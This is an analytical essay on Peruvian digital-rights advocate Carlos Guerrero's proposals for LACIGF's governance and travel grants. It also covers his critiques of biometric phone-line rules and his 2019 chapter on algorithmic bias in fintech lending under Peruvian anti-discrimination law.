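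These rules would keep out organisations that exist only on paper. Guerrero had complained in 2017 that people without legitimacy had captured some of Peru's spaces for public participation, which may explain the caution. But the staffing rule would also exclude genuine groups that depend on volunteers, such as the Youth Observatory, which had organised four regional meetings by 2019. Evidence of past work would be a better test than paid staff, especially since Guerrero said he wanted broad and diverse participation.

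Guerrero wanted to drop a 2018 requirement that candidates bring, or be able to bring, money to the fund that supports LACIGF. Guerrero still thought civil society should contribute, since the other sectors did, and proposed voluntary payments through a membership scheme. A public consultation would settle the details, and the Association for Progressive Communications, an international network of civil society groups, was a possible model. The scheme would be an improvement if groups could hold a seat without paying, but it would bring back the financial barrier Guerrero wanted to remove if only paying members could stand or vote.

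LACIGF's 2021 bylaws gave each of the four sectors three seats on the main committee, up from two. It is unclear whether LACIGF kept the staffing or funding rules, or set up a membership scheme.

#### Programme, governments and data

LACNIC already consulted the public on topics, but Guerrero thought the list of topics was too narrow and wanted people to be able to propose their own sessions, as they could at the global IGF. These sessions would start as one-hour or 15-minute slots before the opening or during breaks. Guerrero also asked for more small-group discussions, which LACIGF had tried once in 2018 and Youth LACIGF had planned from the start.

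Of Guerrero's proposals, open sessions are the closest to something LACIGF later adopted. The 2021 bylaws created a committee to select workshops, and a plan by LACIGF (2024) includes a call for the community to submit them. But the workshops must fit topics chosen beforehand, which gives proposers less freedom than Guerrero wanted. LACIGF could also have copied the idea from the global IGF rather than from Guerrero.

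To attract more governments, Guerrero suggested using the contacts that national forums had already made. By his figures, 90% of the region's countries had a national initiative and 40% had held at least two editions, with state bodies taking part. LACIGF might eventually link its meeting to eLAC, where the region's governments meet. Peru's experience suggests contacts alone would not be enough. In 2017, 21 people from government attended the national forum, yet Guerrero wrote that year that the Peruvian government had always been indifferent to LACIGF.

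Guerrero also wanted LACIGF to publish anonymous attendance figures by gender, age, country and sector, and to open the meetings where panels were chosen. Publishing the figures would have taken little work, because LACNIC already kept the registration data. He also proposed a public list of volunteers willing to speak, translate or give technical help, and mailing lists on subjects such as net neutrality to keep discussions going between meetings.

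LACIGF (2019) announced at the close of the August 2019 forum in La Paz that about 313 people had attended, 43% of them women, and that 31% of those registered were under 30. These figures met part of the request, but they do not show who chose the panels or why.

#### Travel grants

Guerrero's most detailed proposal concerned the forum's attendance grants, which covered either a plane ticket or a hotel. Under his proposal, applicants from abroad would be eligible only for tickets, and hotel grants would go to people in the host country who had to travel from another town.

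Guerrero gave the example of a forum in Mexico City, where the hotel may cost a Central American up to three times as much as the flight. Most applicants from nearby countries will therefore ask for the hotel grant, and each one who gets it takes a place from someone further away who could pay for a flight but not for the hotel as well. Guerrero expected that if foreigners could apply only for plane tickets, those with cheap flights would stop applying, which would leave more grants for people who depended on them.

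Suppose, for example, that the hotel costs $600, a flight from Guatemala $200 and a flight from Argentina $800. With a hotel grant, the Guatemalan pays $200 and the Argentine $800, while with a ticket grant, each pays $600. Switching to ticket grants helps the Argentine, as Guerrero intended, but triples the cost for the Guatemalan, who may be the poorer of the two.

Guerrero also expected the change to pay for more grants, which is doubtful. At these prices, $2,400 buys four hotel stays but only three flights from Argentina. The number of grants would rise only if many went to people with short flights, the applicants Guerrero hoped to discourage. Choosing people by financial need would address the problem more directly. Guerrero did propose priorities for the grants, but they were for LGBTIQ+ applicants and students under 25.

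Youth LACIGF tried something similar in August 2019. It gave seven people economy-class tickets to La Paz but did not cover lodging, food or insurance. It also asked each of them to give a presentation and write an article, in line with Guerrero's view that LACIGF should expect more of its grant holders. Guilherme Alves led the group in charge of these grants, so it is unclear how much of the design was Guerrero's. All seven recipients came from South America, possibly because of the location, though the cost of lodging may also have deterred applicants from Central America and the Caribbean.

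## Arguments about regulating technology and AI, 2018 to 2019

In September 2018 Guerrero, by then probably Hiperderecho's policy director, spoke about regulating technology at ComexPerú, a Peruvian business association. He said that any such regulation should answer certain questions, including whether regulating is the most suitable means and whether the rule is proportionate.

To answer the question about means, a legislator has to compare a new rule with the alternatives, such as enforcing an existing law. A rule can do better than the alternatives and still be disproportionate if it intrudes on many people for a small gain. Guerrero had already objected on those grounds to the duty to keep everyone's phone records for three years.

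These questions put the burden of proof on whoever wants to regulate, which probably suited an audience of businesses. But the answers can also support regulation if companies are harming people and existing remedies don't work.

### Fingerprint checks for phone lines

Three months before the talk, *Identidad Biométrica en Perú* (Guerrero and Borgioli, 2018) had criticised a rule that does poorly on both questions. Since 2017, anyone in Peru who buys a mobile line or makes changes to one has had to give a fingerprint, which the phone company checks against the database of RENIEC, the national identity registry.

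Congress and the government wanted to prevent extortion and the resale of stolen phones. Guerrero and Borgioli saw no benefit to the identity system itself, and wrote that the state had already tried several strategies against extortion without much success. Their source was *Celulares, policías y ladrones* ("Mobile phones, police and thieves"), which Guerrero had posted under his own name on Hiperderecho's blog on 7 July 2016. They gave no extortion figures from before and after the rule, so they did not show that the rule had failed.

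The fingerprint rule was one of more than ten laws on crime between 2015 and 2017. Others included Legislative Decree 1182 and laws that raised prison sentences or required security cameras in businesses open to the public. Guerrero and Borgioli thought these measures impressed the public but had little technical basis and did not address the causes of crime. They also feared that the cameras would next be used for live facial recognition, though they acknowledged that RENIEC had never planned for it.

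They started from the hypothesis that the way Peru had built its biometric system threatened rights, but they ended up fairly positive about RENIEC. It had raised the share of the population with identification from 59% in 2005 to almost 99% in 2011, and its practices seemed, at least in theory, to meet international privacy standards. They thought the danger came from newcomers who used RENIEC's database for purposes it was not designed for, mainly policing. They had no obvious reason to go easy on a state database, since Privacy International, a British group that campaigns against surveillance, had funded the research.

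They may still have been too generous. They cited two RENIEC departments' ISO 9001 certificates as part of their evidence, but that standard covers quality management, not data protection. They also wrote that nobody had recorded a leak of biometric data from RENIEC, which is true only if photos of faces do not count. In April 2018 Hiperderecho itself had found a flaw in a web application that RENIEC had built for the health ministry to look up children's medical histories. Anyone who put a person's identity number into a certain web address could see the photo from that person's identity card, and could have downloaded millions of such photos. The state fixed the flaw within 48 hours of Hiperderecho's report.

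Guerrero and Borgioli were more worried about the security of other institutions. They cited two 2017 posts on Hiperderecho's blog as examples of poor security in other state bodies, including one by Guerrero about an online survey of LGBTI people. Private companies that used RENIEC's service did not have to follow its security standards either, although the data protection law applied to them. Any properly registered company could apply for access. RENIEC's standard contract forbade customers to store or sell the data and set a heavy fine for doing so, but RENIEC checked compliance only selectively.

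The data protection law treats biometric data as sensitive, the most protected category. It binds private companies without exception, but public bodies can process data without consent for national defence, public security and criminal investigations. People therefore have the least protection in the area where legislators were expanding fingerprint use fastest.

Another rule from this period shows why legislators should consider alternatives first. The 2018 budget law made RENIEC's fingerprint checks free for all public and private bodies to improve public safety. RENIEC, which had charged private companies for each check, complained that it had lost 12 million soles. On 5 June 2018, about six months after Congress passed the measure, the congressional budget committee voted unanimously to repeal it.

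Guerrero and Borgioli thought it naive to expect a return to identification without biometrics. They wanted each system to have a narrow purpose, and suggested replacing the central database with separate ones that could exchange information, so that a single attack could not expose everything. Separating the databases would sacrifice some of the efficiency they had credited to RENIEC's central control. In Argentina, by comparison, several bodies ran systems that rarely worked together. They also called for an independent security audit and for outside groups, including consumer associations, to monitor the system.

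### Lending and algorithmic bias

In 2019 Guerrero turned from the state's use of technology to its use by private lenders. In *Algorithmic bias* (2019), he looked for bias in fintech, the industry that uses new technology to provide financial services such as loans and mobile payments. Algorithmic bias occurs when an automated system treats some people unfairly because of its design or the data it learned from. Hiperderecho's web version has no individual byline, but APC's *Global Information Society Watch 2019* (2019), the collection in which the piece appeared, credits "Carlos Guerrero Argote".

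Guerrero gave three reasons for starting with fintech companies. They used a lot of technology, including AI, and more than half of those in Peru sold directly to consumers. They also promised to bring financial services to people banks had excluded, so discrimination would undermine one of the main arguments in their favour.

Guerrero cited a 2018 survey by the Inter-American Development Bank and Finnovista, an organisation that promotes fintech, which counted 57 fintech ventures in Peru and growth of 256% in a year. If the percentage refers to the number of ventures, there had been only 16 the year before. At an industry forum in Lima in May 2019, the vice minister of economy promised to support favourable regulation. Meanwhile, a search for "fintech" in Peru's national repository of research papers produced eight results. Guerrero compared raising the question of AI discrimination in Peru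 at this stage to discussing rocket science with a pre-industrial audience.

Guerrero concentrated on lenders because they were widely thought to use AI to assess applications. The evidence for this was weak. Guerrero cited only a 2016 article on how to define fintech, not a study of Peruvian lenders, so some lenders may have used simple rules or human staff instead.

### Differentiated and discriminatory treatment

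Peru's Constitution bans discrimination. A person who discriminates can face up to four years in prison, and regulators can fine or close a business that does. But the Constitution also protects freedom of contract, so a bank may refuse a loan to someone with a record of not repaying. Guerrero saw no reason an algorithm could not lawfully do the same.

Peruvian consumer law distinguishes *differentiated* from *discriminatory* treatment. A business gives differentiated treatment, which is legal, when it has objective and justified grounds to restrict or refuse a service. If its reasons are purely subjective and arbitrary, the treatment is discriminatory and illegal. Guerrero used two credit cases to illustrate the difference.

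In 1999 a woman applied for a credit card from Ripley, a department store. She submitted her personal details, a copy of her identity document and a credit card from another bank. Two weeks later Ripley refused because she lived in La Victoria, a Lima district that it considered dangerous and where it had trouble verifying addresses and collecting debts. She complained to INDECOPI, the consumer protection authority, that Ripley had ignored her income and credit record. INDECOPI first dismissed the complaint, then upheld it on appeal. It accepted that a customer's district could be an objective reason for a stricter policy, but not the only reason for a refusal.

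The second case began in 2013, when a retired woman sued the state-owned Banco de la Nación. The bank had refused her a loan because she was 85 and it lent only to people up to 83. It argued that the age limit was objective. The Constitutional Tribunal held that age alone could not justify refusing credit, and that the bank should have considered her vulnerability as an older person.

Neither refusal was arbitrary in the everyday sense, since debts may have been harder to collect in La Victoria and an 85-year-old is more likely than a younger borrower to die before repaying. Ripley and the bank lost because they relied on one fact about the applicant without assessing the rest of her situation. This matters for AI because a lender could easily show that a model's patterns are statistically objective, but under these rulings a real correlation between district and default would not be enough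 to justify a refusal.

An automated system that refuses a loan solely because of the applicant's address would therefore fail the test, just as Ripley did. Guerrero reached the same conclusion for age and gender, and pointed out that the doctrine is not limited to decisions made by people. This seems right for consumer law, where the question is how the business treated the customer. The criminal offence is harder to apply, because a crime normally requires intent and a lender may not know what its model has learned.

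Most models, however, use many facts at once. Suppose a lender starts every applicant at 500 points and approves those who reach 600. It adds up to 150 points for income and up to 150 for payment history, and subtracts 250 for living in La Victoria. The best possible applicant from La Victoria gets 550 points, so nobody from the district can qualify, even though the lender can truthfully say that it considered three factors. An identical applicant from another district gets 800. If the penalty were 100 points, the best applicant from La Victoria would get 700 and the loan, which looks much more like the differentiated treatment that INDECOPI allowed.

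A court that asked only how many factors the lender used would treat the two versions alike. It would do better to ask whether changing the address, with everything else the same, would turn a refusal into an approval, and whether a strong record could ever make up for the address. But these questions would still miss a model that is never given an address but uses information that varies by district, such as where people shop. Guerrero did not discuss these cases, and the two rulings do not clearly settle them.

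Guerrero noted that fintech companies might defend themselves by saying they need stricter rules than banks because they are more vulnerable and face greater risks, but he left the question open. The Ripley ruling suggests a partial answer. A small lender's greater risk could justify asking for more information or a better payment record, but it is hard to see why it would justify looking at only one fact.

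### Evidence of bias

Guerrero's evidence of actual discrimination came from the websites of two lenders. Fio required applicants to be between 21 and 65, and Tappoyo between 20 and 70. Guerrero thought published conditions like these could help predict how a company's AI would behave, and that other companies probably discriminated without saying so.

The age limits are a legitimate concern. Both upper limits are well below the limit of 83 that the Tribunal had rejected, and both lower limits exclude some adults. The companies could argue that they are private while Banco de la Nación is state-owned, but Ripley was private too. Still, an age limit on a website is a policy that someone at the company chose, and a clerk could apply it with a paper form. It is not evidence of what a model learned from data. Guerrero did not examine any lender's system or compare any lender's decisions on different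 groups, so APC's chapter identifies a legal risk but does not show that AI was discriminating against Peruvian borrowers.

Guerrero blamed the difficulty of finding such evidence on the technology. He argued that if a lender set its algorithm to refuse all women, or everyone with an indigenous surname, it would be very hard to prove. That is true for a single applicant, who sees only one refusal, but he went too far in suggesting that discrimination seemed impossible to identify. Without understanding how the model works, a regulator with access to a lender's records could compare refusal rates for similar applicants, and researchers could submit pairs of applications that differ only in surname or district.

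Peru's data protection law also gave applicants a limited tool, which Guerrero did not mention here but had described with Borgioli a year earlier. The law requires private companies to let people find out how their data is processed and correct it. An applicant could use this to discover that a lender had the wrong address, but probably not to learn how much the address had counted.

### Recommendations and later law

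Guerrero addressed five recommendations to Peruvian civil society organisations:

1. Take part in forums on the use and development of AI, so as to learn enough to judge it from a human rights perspective.
2. Demand that fintech companies use AI ethically and, in particular, are transparent about it.
3. Demand that the government follow international guidelines when it makes AI policy.
4. Encourage universities to study the economic, social and regulatory effects of AI in depth.
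5. Support fintech and other technology that brings vulnerable people into the financial system, provided that it respects human rights and does not discriminate.

None of the recommendations calls for a new law against algorithmic discrimination. This fits Guerrero's view in the ComexPerú talk that Peru's existing rules on discrimination were well defined and could apply to fintech. But those rules only help if someone detects a breach, and the recommendations are vague about how to do that. Demanding that lenders explain each refusal, or that INDECOPI test their systems, would have been more useful than a general call for transparency.

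In 2023, Peru passed Law 31814, which promotes the use of AI for economic and social development. The government issued detailed regulations under the law in 2025, and Peru also has a national AI strategy for 2026 to 2030. No source connects Guerrero with the law, the regulations or the strategy.

The 2025 regulation sets duties according to risk and phases them in. A private company with a high-risk system must keep an up-to-date record of it and be transparent about the algorithm. In certain fields, including finance, it must also arrange human supervision. Companies with acceptable-risk systems have fewer duties, mainly to comply with data protection law and act ethically.

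The transparency duty is close to Guerrero's second recommendation, and supervision could catch a refusal as crude as Ripley's. But a supervisor who reviews one application at a time may not notice that a model is rejecting almost everyone from the same district. An impact assessment could reveal this if it compared results across groups, but the regulation makes these assessments optional for private companies.
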